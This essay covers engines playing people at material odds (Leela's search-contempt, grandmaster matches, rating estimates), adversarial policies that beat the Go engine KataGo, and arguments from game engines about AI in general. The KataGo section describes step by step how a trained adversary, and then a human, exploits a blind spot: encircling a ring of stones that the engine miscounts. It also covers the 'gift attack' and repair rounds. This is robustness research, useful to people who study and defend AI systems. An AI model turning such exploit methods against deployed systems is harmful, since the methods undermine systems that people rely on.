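Suppose Leela is evaluating a trap that has only one good reply. Early in the search, 20% of the effort goes to that reply and the rest to replies that fall into the trap. As a normal search continues, it finds that the one good reply refutes the trap and shifts nearly all its effort there. The trap now looks worthless, so Leela makes some solid move and loses slowly. Search-contempt freezes the opponent's replies at the early proportions. Leela then searches its own moves as deeply as it can but continues to treat the trap as one that works about four times in five. Joshi credits the method with about 150 Elo points against people online.

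Leela's odds versions also avoid even exchanges, because these increase the human's relative advantage. In titotal's games at queen odds, the human starts with 39 points of material against 30, a surplus of 30%. If both sides lose all their bishops and knights, the count is 27 against 18, and the surplus is 50%. A forum member thought that avoiding exchanges worked because people fall for tricks, and that it would probably fail against engines. Kaufman (2025) argued in reply, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4 against any opponent. The odds versions also did much better than normal engines against human-like programs, though he thought their advantage was probably smaller against traditional engines.

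### Grandmasters against Leela

In March 2024, before the specially trained networks, David Navara became the first top player to face Leela in a public match at knight odds. Navara, a Czech grandmaster, was then ranked 24th in the world at rapid chess. Leela had already played 24 games against strong blitz players at five minutes plus three seconds per move, winning 19 and losing two. Kaufman called Navara the underdog because those results implied a rating of 2956 for Leela at knight odds, compared with Navara's 2876. The two sides had agreed to adjust the human's time after every second game, and Kaufman did not expect Navara to be able to reduce it.

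Navara won the first two games easily, cut his time to 3'+2" and later to 3'+1", and still won the match 7–3. This time, an expert had overestimated the engine. By the Elo formula, Navara's score puts Leela's rating at about 2730, more than 200 points below Kaufman's figure.

Kaufman had warned that a player in a public match has more reason to try than someone playing for fun, and Navara prepared hard. According to Sadler, he played through more than 250 games by hand, because his software couldn't handle the unusual starting position, and worked out set-ups that he used in every game. He also wrote five rules for himself, including to exchange queens when possible and keep the position quiet.

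Leela's results improved sharply over the next two years:

| Human player | Date | Leela plays without | Time control | Human's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara | March 2024 | Knight | 5'+3" to 3'+1" | 7 of 10 |
| Aleksandr Lenderman | By November 2024 | Knight | 15'+10" | 3 of 18 |
| Joel Benjamin | By February 2025 | Knight | 60'+30" | 4.5 of 8 |
| Danny Gormally | By April 2025 | Rook | 5'+3" | 1 of 30 |
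| Hikaru Nakamura | By May 2025 | Knight | 3'+2" | 2 of 16 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Mid-2025 | Rook | 3'+2" | 4.5 of 14 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | By mid-2025 | Queen | Bullet (about a minute) | Drawn match |
| Jeffery Xiong | March 2026 | Queen, for a knight | 3'+1" | 20 of 34 |

Leela's games with Lenderman were unofficial. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) compares them with three matches that Komodo Dragon had played at the same speed and handicap. Leela scored 83%, while Dragon had scored only 33%. If their opponents were about equally strong, the new network was about 400 rating points stronger than Dragon when playing without a knight. Kaufman later gave Leela's total as 19 wins, 3 draws and 2 losses, and added that Lenderman had begun to play too fast after ten games.

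Benjamin, the grandmaster who had helped prepare Deep Blue for its match with Kasparov, played the only grandmaster match in the table at close to tournament speed. Leela won one game, lost two and drew five. An international master who had seen how an earlier version performed had given it very slim chances of winning even one.

### Nakamura's three matches

Nakamura, the world number two, is among the best blitz players alive. He meant to play only three games at knight odds. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Nakamura won the first game, lost the next two, and kept playing because he wanted a second win. He never got one, and he lost ten games in a row. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) noted that his two points out of 16 against a top engine would count as an achievement even without the handicap. Other players from the world's top fifty had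 scored 4% in 80 games against the same version of the engine, without winning any.

Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela* quotes Nakamura remarking during the games on how often he went wrong in positions that looked fine to him: "I think I'm okay and then I'm not okay at all." In another account, players on Lichess, the free site where the bots play, describe losing from positions they were convinced they would win even against Carlsen. These players knew that their extra piece should win, but they misjudged how likely they were to go wrong over the next forty moves. An evaluation based on perfect play doesn't measure that likelihood either.

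After the defeat, Nakamura still expected to win comfortably at rook odds, while Kaufman expected an even match. Nakamura lost 4.5 to 9.5, although he had white in eight of the 14 games. Kaufman writes that Nakamura was surprised to lose at all, especially by that much.

The bigger handicap helped Nakamura only a little. His score corresponds to a rating gap of about 340 points at knight odds and about 130 at rook odds, so having an extra rook instead of an extra knight was worth some 210 points to him. Part of that gain came from playing White, which the Leela team values at about 100 points in handicap games. Kaufman's forecast of an even match was not far off, since a player with equal chances would do as badly as Nakamura about once in 15 such matches.

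### A queen for a knight, then two knights

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize that Kaufman offered in March 2026 to the first titled player who could win a run of 30 blitz games against a version of Leela that starts without its queen, while its opponent starts without a knight. At first, each player had three minutes per game with no added time. Leela scored over 86% in some 300 games against international masters and a grandmaster, so Kaufman allowed an extra second per move.

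The one-second increment mattered because beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average. Over 70 moves, a player with three minutes has 2.6 seconds per move, and the increment raises this to 3.6. Even so, several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, who is rated over 2700 in blitz, won by 20 points to 14 after a losing score on his first day. Xiong said that many one-minute games against the queenless version had been good practice. The runner-up, the international master Felix Xie, scored 25 points to Leela's 32.

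Drawing was fairly easy, because Leela usually allowed a repetition when it was still far behind. Winning was much harder because Leela tended to close the position, so its opponents often couldn't make progress without giving some material back. Many then failed to win endings where they were still a piece ahead.

A second challenge opened on 21 March, with Leela missing both knights. The prize was for the first player to have at least ten wins and be ahead overall, at three minutes with no increment. Kaufman considered two knights a slightly larger handicap than a queen for a knight, but he expected it would again take someone of about Xiong's class to win. He had removed the increment again because an international master, Kacper Drozdowski, convincingly beat this version in test games with a one-second increment, which he had not managed in the first challenge.

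### How much thinking time is worth

Christopher Whittington, who has written chess programs since 1980, objected to the first challenge, arguing that blitz results proved nothing because people make blind errors at such speeds. He wanted the organisers to try half an hour or an hour per game. In *Queen for Knight challenge*, Kaufman (2026) agreed that slow games are more interesting, but said that titled players rarely want to play them for a small prize and that longer games make it harder to detect whether players are consulting another engine. Kaufman likened a strong grandmaster playing with three minutes plus one second per move to an ordinary 2200 player with half an hour.

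A tournament at a club in Jerusalem had partly met Whittington's demand. In November 2025, 19 strong players faced Leela there, mostly on real boards, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) says the organisers paid prizes for wins and draws and ruled out cheating. Leela played at blitz speed on a home computer, with up to 12 games running at once.

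At rook odds, Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents' average rating was 2166, which gives Leela a performance rating of 2321. Every player who beat Leela scored at least 97% on Lichess's measure of accuracy, which reflects how much each move damages a player's chances. The players who lost did not simply give away pieces, and some of them scored 90–92%. Most of the players were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often better than their ratings, so 2321 may be a little low.

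In blitz at 3'+2", the same handicap had given Leela a performance rating of 2909 against players from the world's top fifty. The difference of nearly 600 points comes from the human players, since Leela moved quickly at both time controls. It also fits a rule Kaufman had suggested some months before, that a person gains about 200 points when their thinking time triples. Over 40 moves, 3'+2" gives a player four minutes and 20 seconds, and 90'+30" gives 110 minutes. That is 25 times as much, or nearly three triplings, which by the rule should add about 590 points. Ninety games are too few to justify such close agreement, but the rule seems to be roughly right.

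The Leela team estimates from the tournament that, in slow chess, Leela would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds. Only two of the tournament games were at knight odds, so the second estimate needs more support. Benjamin's match provides some. He was rated around 2470 and scored 56%, which implies a rating of about 2425 for Leela at that time. Adding the 150 points for search-contempt gives 2575. Kaufman recalls that the figure was 2100 a decade earlier.

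Leela also improved quickly at rook odds. When the team introduced the rook-odds version in February 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* (2024) predicted that it would play at a strength of 2300 to 2500 on the international scale in rapid games. Less than two years later, Leela was performing in that range against people who had several times as long to think.

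### Who keeps playing, and who stops

Most of the evidence about Leela's handicap play comes from Lichess rather than tournaments. By December 2025 the bots had played over a million games there, nearly 700,000 of them without a queen. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* sorts a large number of these games by handicap, speed and the human's rating. Leela seemed weaker in the writer's own games than in the graphs, and the writer suspects that the graphs inflate its rating by a couple of hundred points.

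One likely reason is that people who start winning regularly stop or move on to a smaller handicap, while those who keep losing try again. Suppose two players have the same rating. One wins three of four games and stops, and the other wins four of 40. Their average success rate is about 42%, but together they won only seven of 44 games, or 16%. In one of the graphs, a single user with more than a thousand games produced a visible spike.

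People also tend to copy Leela's fast pace and leave much of their time unused. One commenter admitted to resigning earlier than usual because the games don't count and Leela always accepts a rematch. Even Nakamura resigned early. Kaufman thinks Nakamura might have scored three points instead of two if he had played on in bad positions, which would lower the implied rating gap from about 340 points to 255.

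A prize challenge is biased in the opposite direction, because it ends as soon as a human is ahead. Xiong's 20–14 win is the best result anyone achieved, and he had no reason to continue once he had won. A fairer measure is the bot's performance against the whole field at 3'+1", which the Leela Chess Zero project estimates at about 2580 on the international blitz scale.

Players can also have different aims. After Nakamura's rook-odds match, Pablo Restrepo, a Colombian amateur who plays as Catecan, tried to equal his score. In several games he blocked the position with his pawns and then moved his king back and forth until the game was drawn. He scored 2.5 points in 14 games, all from draws. Given Restrepo's rating of 2082, that score implies a rating of about 2350 for Leela. Kaufman estimated Leela's rating at rook odds on the same site as 3050, based on a slightly slower speed and a wider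 range of players, so no single rating fits both results.

The size of the bias for top players is harder to judge. Navara did more than 200 points better than Kaufman's online figures implied, about as much as the Lichess analysis would have predicted. The Jerusalem results suggest a smaller bias. Online blitz games, combined with the rule about thinking time, predicted a performance of about 2320 there, almost exactly what Leela achieved. The blitz results can't have been badly inflated unless the rule was wrong by a similar amount.

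### Subtracting 200 points a pawn

An essay on how well people can foresee the effects of superhuman AI used chess to make a definite forecast. It put AlphaZero at about 3500 and cited Kaufman for the claim that a pawn is worth around 200 Elo points. Losing the queen should then bring AlphaZero down to about 1500, so a grandmaster rated 2500 "should reliably crush" it. (Nine pawns for the queen would give 1700, but the conclusion would be the same.)

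In March 2025, Kaufman estimated that a person needed a Lichess blitz rating of 2550 to break even with Leela at queen odds, with Leela playing White and each side having five minutes plus three seconds per move. He expected a typical international master (international rating 2400) to come out ahead and a typical FIDE master (2300) to come out behind. That puts the break-even point near an international rating of 2350, which is 850 points above the essay's forecast.

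The essay assumed that a piece is worth the same number of rating points at every level, but its value depends on who is playing. titotal quotes Kaufman, who put a knight at around a thousand points when the weaker player is an international master. As a 2400 player, he could give a knight to someone rated 1800. An 1800 player can probably give one to a 1400, a 1400 to an 1100 and an 1100 to a 900. Between average eight-year-olds, a knight may be worth only 50 points, because either child is likely to lose a piece soon anyway.

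Each further piece removed also lowers Leela's rating by less than the first. Kaufman estimated Leela's rating at 5'+3" as 3200 with knight odds and 2550 with queen odds. By textbook values, a queen is worth six points more than a knight, so each of those points reduced Leela's rating by about 110 Elo. The Leela team's rule of thumb, from December 2024, was only 70 Elo per point.

These two effects explain why the forecast was too low for Leela, but they would also make it too low for Stockfish, when in fact it was too high. titotal, with an estimated rating of 1100, scored 90% against Stockfish without its queen, so Stockfish performed at about 700. Kaufman's examples mostly involve people giving odds to people, and a strong human who is a knight down tries to set traps, while Stockfish sets them only by accident.

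| Engine without its queen | Conditions | Rating of an even opponent |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, the essay's forecast | Not stated | 1500 |
| Stockfish 14, from titotal's results | One second a move for Stockfish | About 700 |
| Leela, Kaufman's estimate | 5'+3" for the human | About 2350 |
| Leela, by the rule for thinking time | 90'+30" for the human | About 1850 |

Stockfish and Leela are close in strength when they have all their pieces, but differ by more than 1,600 points when they play without their queens. The speed of the games explains some of this gap, but most of it probably comes from how the engines choose their moves. No single conversion from pawns to Elo could have predicted both results. The essay's forecast may have been reasonable for AlphaZero, which nobody trained to play without a queen, but it was a poor guide to what a similar program could do once trained for it.

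The last line of the table is an extrapolation. A player at 90'+30" has about 16 times as much time as at 5'+3", which by Kaufman's rule is worth 500 rating points. If the rule holds for queen odds, a grandmaster rated 2500 would be 650 points stronger than Leela in slow games and would score about 98%. The essay's conclusion about grandmasters would then still be correct, even though its figure of 1500 is several hundred points too low.

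At 5'+3", the same grandmaster would be only 150 points ahead and would score about 70%. In even faster games, the advantage can disappear. Jaan Ehlvest, once the world's fifth-ranked player and still rated 2532 at 63, lost three games out of four to the queenless Leela at three minutes each. He thought he lost mainly because he moved too fast. Kaufman, at 78, says he generally loses to it in blitz and wins when he has more time.

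## Positions that people understand and engines do not

A grandmaster playing blitz may need an extra queen for an even game against a top chess engine, and the best Go player in the world needs two stones against a top Go engine. Even so, Go engines can miss things in a position that a person would see. A program that plays like a beginner can beat the Go engine KataGo in nearly every game without a handicap, and people have learned to do the same.

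### A beginner that beats KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training another program, the adversary, to beat it. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. The adversary learned much as KataGo had, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to choose its opponent's replies.

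The first adversary exploited the scoring rules for computer Go. It got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under those rules, then passed as well, which ended the game. The team then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and trained a new adversary. The new adversary, trained with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, found a weakness in how KataGo judges positions.

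| Continuations KataGo examines per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 continuations, KataGo is already much stronger than any person. At ten million, each move takes over an hour on an expensive home computer. The last two percentages are uncertain by more than ten points either way, but more search clearly helps KataGo, though it doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers took five positions from games KataGo had lost at the million setting and let it examine a billion continuations in each, it still chose a losing move every time.

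The adversary is otherwise bad at Go. The team put it on a public server, where it played over 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. An Elo comparison with KataGo is meaningless, because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and one of the researchers, a novice, beats the adversary. The Elo formula would put the adversary more than 600 points above KataGo, based on its 97.3% score against KataGo.

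When one player is stronger, the winner is normally the easiest thing to predict. But anyone who had watched the adversary play people would have predicted the wrong winner for its games against the engine.

### Counting around a ring

In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying all its liberties, the empty points next to it. A surrounded group is safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Otherwise its survival often depends on how many liberties it has, and beginners learn to count them in their first lessons.

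The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones join up into a ring.
2. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside, while taking enough of the rest of the board for its capture to decide the game.
3. The attacker cuts off the ring's last means of escape before KataGo defends it.

In one game that Wang and colleagues describe, KataGo put its chance of winning above 90% before move 10. The adversary then took more than 100 moves to surround KataGo's ring of stones. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found. In a typical game against the adversary, KataGo's estimate stays above 99% for most of the game and then drops sharply, often just one move before the capture.

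David Wu, KataGo's creator, explained the probable cause in the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 blog post. KataGo's network processes the board in layers, and each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a long group, the network has to carry a running total from stone to stone. For example, if the total arriving at a stone from the east is three, and the stone touches one more empty point, the total going west is four.

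Adding up liberties along a group gives the right answer if the group has ends. On a ring, the count can return to its starting point and include the same liberties again. If a ring has six liberties, the count after two laps is twelve, so KataGo may evaluate the group as safe and play elsewhere. A person avoids this mistake by remembering where the count began.

Wu was more than 70% confident in this explanation. One reader doubted it because KataGo correctly handles many other problems with surrounded groups, but Wu answered that this supported his explanation. If someone edits a position to break the ring while keeping the inner group surrounded, KataGo no longer misjudges it. Wang and colleagues did the same with a position from a real game. Changing the colour of one stone broke the ring and transformed KataGo's evaluation, although it changed the true score by at most one point.

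Wu estimates that large rings in danger probably occur in fewer than one in a thousand normal games. A faulty way of counting therefore gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time, and self-play rarely penalised it.

### Pelrine's 14 wins

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. On a Go server he won more than 90% of his games against the top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Shin Jinseo, who received a two-stone head start against KataGo in 2026, didn't use this weakness.

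In February 2023 the Financial Times reported that Pelrine had won 14 of 15 games. He had no computer help during play, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. Pelrine's method worked almost every time, whereas Lee Sedol couldn't repeat his one win against AlphaGo, which collapsed after move 78.

Players had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. On a Go forum, RobertJasiek shared the news with congratulations in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, but couldn't tell from the newspaper which program had lost. Choi's Korean report, *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*, had a subheading saying that humans overestimate AI, but its English headline got the winner wrong. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher and co-author of the study, told the Financial Times that people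 had been "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines".

Adam Gleave, who managed the project, told Marcus in *David beats Go-liath* that the team began with a hand-built position that KataGo completely misjudged, and that finding an attack after that "wasn't that hard". In one hand-built position that the paper describes, Black can always win by following a simple rule. If White plays between two of Black's groups, Black connects them, and otherwise Black connects any other two. Yet KataGo loses 40% of the time when it plays Black against itself. A person can see that the rule covers every continuation, but KataGo has to find the right reply at every move.

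The weakness is not limited to one program. People have since used rings to beat several engines, including FineArt. Some readers at first thought only one program had the fault, because the adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman engines. One of the researchers replied that a novice should win practically none and that Pelrine had beaten Leela Zero by hand, and the reader who had raised the point withdrew it.

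### Attempts at repair

Wu responded quickly, spending hours in December 2022 picking out ring positions by hand, and KataGo began starting about 0.08% of its practice games from them. By May 2023, a new network beat the original adversary in all 50 games while examining only 32 continuations per move.

Wang and colleagues then resumed the adversary's training against the repaired networks, and its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 continuations. The adversary still won by capturing rings, but in one sample game the ring was on the side of the board instead of in a corner. The extra training took about half as much computing as the original attack. The researchers guessed that reaching a 90% win rate would take several times more computing than the original attack, so the repair had at least made attacks harder.

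Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of repair:

- KataGo's own method, which adds known ring positions to its training.
- Nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo then learned to stop it.
- A different kind of network, a vision transformer, which doesn't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour.

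In every case they trained a fresh attacker against the result.

| Version of the defender | Continuations per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers received different amounts of training, so the table doesn't rank the defenders. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, adds that the attack on the December 2023 network won only 27% of games at 65,536 continuations. The higher figure for May 2024 comes from a different attacker, so it doesn't mean that KataGo had become worse.

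Wu had suspected that the network misjudged rings because of its neighbour-to-neighbour design, though he said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer that won two of three games against professionals, and it misjudged rings too. This counts against that part of Wu's explanation and makes the rarity of rings in self-play the more likely cause. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu points out that rings vary enormously in size, in the liberties of the groups inside and outside, and in whether either group can live. KataGo seems to learn each variation separately, while a person applies the same count to all of them.

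The repairs partly worked. Each new defender beat the old attacks almost every time, and over the nine rounds the attacker needed 18 times as much computing as the defender. But a defender also has to withstand attacks that nobody has found yet. One late attacker, which had not been exposed to any of the earlier rounds, beat the final defender in 81% of games at 512 continuations but only 4% at 4,096.

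Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo sometimes gives away two stones for no benefit, in a sequence where it would normally capture one back. The attacker arranges the board so that the recapture would recreate an earlier position, which the rules forbid. This "gift attack" won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 continuations. Wu found that the network's predictions didn't change when he changed the repetition rule. The rule almost never matters in that shape, so the network had apparently learned to ignore it. The trap is only two or three moves deep, and more search usually finds it.

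### KataGo since 2025

KataGo has kept improving. According to the project's website, its training run had passed 95 million games when a new and very strong network joined it in April 2026. That summer the developers released their own transformer networks, and AI Sensei promises "fewer misreads in complicated fights" in *Transformers are here*. Lantz's interview with Nate Morse describes enthusiasts who collect positions that KataGo gets wrong so that the developers can train it on them.

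These announcements report greater strength, but none gives results against a newly trained adversary. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* still lists circular groups and small boards among the things that Go programs struggle with. The new transformers have an advantage over the one that Tseng and colleagues tested if their training also includes ring positions. But given the results up to 2024, it would be surprising if a determined attacker found no weakness in them.

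### The hardest problem in an old book

The same interview mentions a third difficulty, problem 120 in *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a collection that the Japanese master Inoue Dōsetsu Inseki compiled in the early 18th century. The position contains huge groups racing to capture each other and shapes that practically never arise in games. A study group around the professional Fujisawa Hideyuki spent 1,000 hours on it, and three amateurs worked on it for even longer. One of them, Thomas Redecker, reports on his website Igo Hatsuyōron 120 (2019) that superhuman programs did very poorly on the problem.

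Redecker compares such a program to a professional with a memory disorder. The program can read out a variation, but it keeps only how good the result was and loses whatever the variation revealed about the strange shapes before it starts on the next one. In ordinary games this hardly matters, because training has already covered similar positions. People studying problem 120, by contrast, get better at it as they go.

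KataGo's developer then trained the program on this one problem for a week, starting its practice games from over 18,000 positions in the amateurs' analysis. It learned the strangest shape in a day or two. It overrated a line for Black for much of the week, until it found the refutation. By the end it had confirmed many of the human moves and added a few new ones, which changed the result to a one-point win for White.

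The program could learn the problem, but only after people had noticed the gap and supplied the positions. It then learned in a week what had taken people thousands of hours, although their work had given it a large head start.

### Fortresses and Plaskett's Puzzle

In chess, the best-known gap concerns fortresses, defensive set-ups that the stronger side can't break however many extra pieces it has. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, another blog post, shows a constructed example in which White has extra rooks but no way to make progress, and Black can safely move the king back and forth. A person soon sees this, but Stockfish evaluates the position as clearly winning for White until its search gets close enough to the draw by the fifty-move rule. According to the post, Leela does no better.

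A commenter explains that Stockfish's developers test every change in a long series of games, and that they had not added fortress detection because it never made the engine enough stronger to justify the extra complexity. The release notes for Stockfish 18, from 2026, say that it evaluates fortresses "significantly better" because of general improvements in its search.

Plaskett's Puzzle is a less clear case. Gijs van Breukelen composed it in the 1970s, and the English grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to the players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987. Only Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, solved it. White is behind in material, and to win must give up a knight and promote pawns to pieces weaker than a queen.

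Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, gave the puzzle to two engines. After 77 seconds, Stockfish 14 rated Black ahead by nearly three pawns, and the winning first move was not among its top five. After 18 minutes, it had found the move and rated White ahead by four pawns. Leela failed on a corrected version of the puzzle even after examining 60 million positions, because 92.5% of them followed a different first move. When the experimenters played the right move for it, Leela found the checkmate after examining 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed about 500 million from the same point.

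Both engines delayed examining a sacrifice because it looked bad, and the grandmasters presumably missed it for the same reason. Tal's solution is impressive, but the puzzle is poor evidence that people understand something engines don't, because everyone else in the room failed to solve it and Stockfish solved it on an ordinary processor in under an hour.

### Do these engines understand the game?

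Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, had long wondered whether AlphaGo "really and deeply understood Go" or relied on vast amounts of data. He took Pelrine's wins as support for his doubts. The ring exposes the kind of failure he had in mind. Someone who understands why a group is in danger should be able to say which changes to the position would matter. Breaking the ring changes KataGo's evaluation even when the break doesn't affect the fight, while the loss of vital liberties often doesn't change it until too late.

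However, KataGo plays well in new positions in every game, which it could not do by recalling old ones. Wu's account suggests that it learned something very close to the idea of a liberty, an empty point next to a group. One correct way to count liberties is to list all these points and count each once. A simpler method is to add up totals from stone to stone without turning back, which miscounts only when a group loops round to meet itself. Wu notes that human programmers often make the same mistake when they forget to have a program mark the places it has already visited. It seems fairer to call KataGo's understanding of liberties incomplete than to say it has none.

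Others reply that such gaps are rare, that developers can repair them, and that they don't affect who wins. This is mostly right for chess. An engine that misjudges a fortress usually loses half a point at worst, and a person must first survive long enough to build one. The Stockfish post also argues that an engine can beat everybody without understanding every position better than everybody.

The reply that such positions are rare and don't affect who wins is much weaker for Go. Rings are rare only when nobody tries to make one, and the adversary makes one in almost every game. The repairs stopped the known attacks, but new ones still worked. The engine's failure to understand rings also decides who wins, at least against an opponent who has learned to exploit it.

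Pelrine chose every move himself when he beat KataGo, and players have always prepared for particular opponents. Some commenters still questioned whether people had really beaten KataGo, since a machine had used a large amount of computing to find the method. One compared this to practising millions of games against a simulation of Magnus Carlsen and then claiming to have beaten him.

The comparison with Carlsen does show one way the games were unfair to KataGo. A professional who lost a large ring in the first game would watch for it in the second, but KataGo began all 15 games with the same network and no memory of the earlier ones. It is superhuman against opponents who play normal Go, but any claim that it can beat anyone has to exclude people who have practised against a copy of it.

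## Arguments from game engines to AI in general

KataGo loses to a strong amateur who builds a ring of stones, yet it beats almost everyone who plays ordinary Go. Engines with records like this can support opposite views about AI. Some writers take them as a warning that people can't picture how far ability can exceed their own. Others find them reassuring, because even a vastly stronger player has to work with the pieces it has.

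### A long scale with people near one end

The warning goes back to a graph that Yudkowsky used in lectures long before AlphaGo and explains in Read the Sequences' *My Childhood Role Model*. In everyday life, he writes, the scale of intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein, because people never deal socially with minds outside that range. His own scale puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end and continues a long way to the right. He spaces them by brain design, arguing that Einstein's brain had the same parts as the village idiot's, perhaps with minor genetic tweaks, and that a chimpanzee's design is much further from both.

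Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, saw the graph at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be far to the right. Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to having himself read about planet-sized computers at twelve, and admitted that this was generalising from fictional evidence.

In 2016 Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo as a real case of AI passing quickly through human-equivalent competence, which he called "a small and undistinguished region". He joked that programs had been level with the best Go players for a week in late January.

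He makes one claim about how much room there is above human ability, another that people underestimate it, and a third about how fast AI will pass people. Measured by ratings and ranks, the human range is wide in both chess and Go. Carlsen's record chess rating is about 2,080 points above a beginner rated 800. If perfect play would be rated 3500 to 4000, as Regan estimates, people cover between two-thirds and three-quarters of the scale from that beginner to perfect play. Amateur Go ranks run from 30 kyu to 7 dan, 36 steps of about one handicap stone each, and perfect play is probably only two to four stones above the best professionals.

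This is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than it looks. He was comparing brains, whereas a beginner and a champion differ mostly in how much they have studied. A game also limits how well anyone can play it. Any adult can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, but that doesn't show that adults are near the limit of intelligence.

The cases give mixed support to the claim that people place the limit too close to themselves. Go professionals probably underestimated perfect play by one or two handicap stones, but those who thought Marion Tinsley was close to perfect at checkers were about right. The Go professionals could also describe a player better than any they had met, because they knew what a stone was worth. People usually have no such unit outside games, for example when asked how much better than the best doctor a doctor could be. They could easily make a larger error there, but the games don't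 show in which direction.

### How long programs took to pass people

AI Impacts (2020), a project that studies the history and likely future of AI, estimated how long programs took to cross the human range in several tasks. Katja Grace, a researcher there, gives the figure for backgammon elsewhere.

| Task | Range | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any person | About 49 years |
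| Go | Beginner to better than any person | Over 30 years |
| Backgammon | Roughly the same | About 20 years |
| Recognising images (ImageNet) | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the crossing from 1957 to 2006. The starting point is a 1957 program rated around 800. That rating comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gives no source for it. The crossing ends when a Swedish list rated the program Rybka 1.2 at 2902, above Kasparov's record of 2851. The two ratings come from different pools of players, so the 2006 date could be off by some years, although Kramnik's loss to Fritz that year fits it well.

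Chess programs gained about 2,100 points in those 49 years, or 43 a year. From then until July 2020, when the best one was rated 3558, they gained 47 a year. Their progress did not slow when they reached human level, so Yudkowsky seems to be right that there is nothing special about that level. But they took half a century to get through the human range.

Progress in Go was less even. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates beginner-level play to before 1987 and superhuman play to 2017. She warns that the early data are poor because programs seldom played in human tournaments. Programs took most of those thirty years to get past amateurs. AlphaGo first beat a professional in October 2015 and beat the world's top-ranked player nineteen months later. Yudkowsky's joke about one week in January refers to this last stretch, while AI Impacts measures the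 whole range. In chess, even the last stretch took about 18 years, from Deep Thought's win over a grandmaster until programs could reliably beat anyone.

Yudkowsky uses "Kasparov Window" for the period in which a machine is partly superhuman but a person can still learn to exploit it. In Go, the window was still open in 2023, when Pelrine beat KataGo.

A year before AlphaGo's match with Lee, Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, had used board games to argue that general AI would also need some time to get from the least skilled work to AI research. If a system acquires many separate skills at different times, its overall ability should rise gradually too. She then listed reasons why general AI might be different. One is that human brains may gain more from extra size than chess programs gain from extra hardware, which she estimates as follows:

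1. Brain size has a standard deviation of about 10%, so doubling a brain is a change of seven standard deviations on a logarithmic scale.
2. Brain size has a correlation of about one-third with intelligence, so doubling it should raise intelligence by about two standard deviations.
3. That may be worth about 300 Elo points, whereas chess programs gain only 30 to 60 points each time their hardware doubles.

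Grace calls the correlations problematic. The calculation extends a weak relationship among people with heads of ordinary size to a brain twice the normal size, which nobody has, so the 300 points are little more than a guess. Her wider point holds up better, since crossing times ranging from three to 49 years are too varied to predict the next one and give no general support to the idea that AI must pass people almost at once.

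### What AlphaZero did not do

The best-known reassuring argument appears in *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*, a post by a user known as Ted on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many members write about risks from AI. (ANI stands for artificial narrow intelligence and AGI for artificial general intelligence.) Ted also made the low forecast for a queenless AlphaZero.

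Ted would bet his life savings that AlphaZero could win 100 games before all the world's grandmasters, working together, won one. But he thinks people should also notice that AlphaZero found no secret shortcut to winning. It rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, experts could make sense of most of its moves, and it lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish. Grandmasters learned from it to push the pawn on the edge of the board a little more often and to worry less about giving up pawns, but they still play much as they did before.

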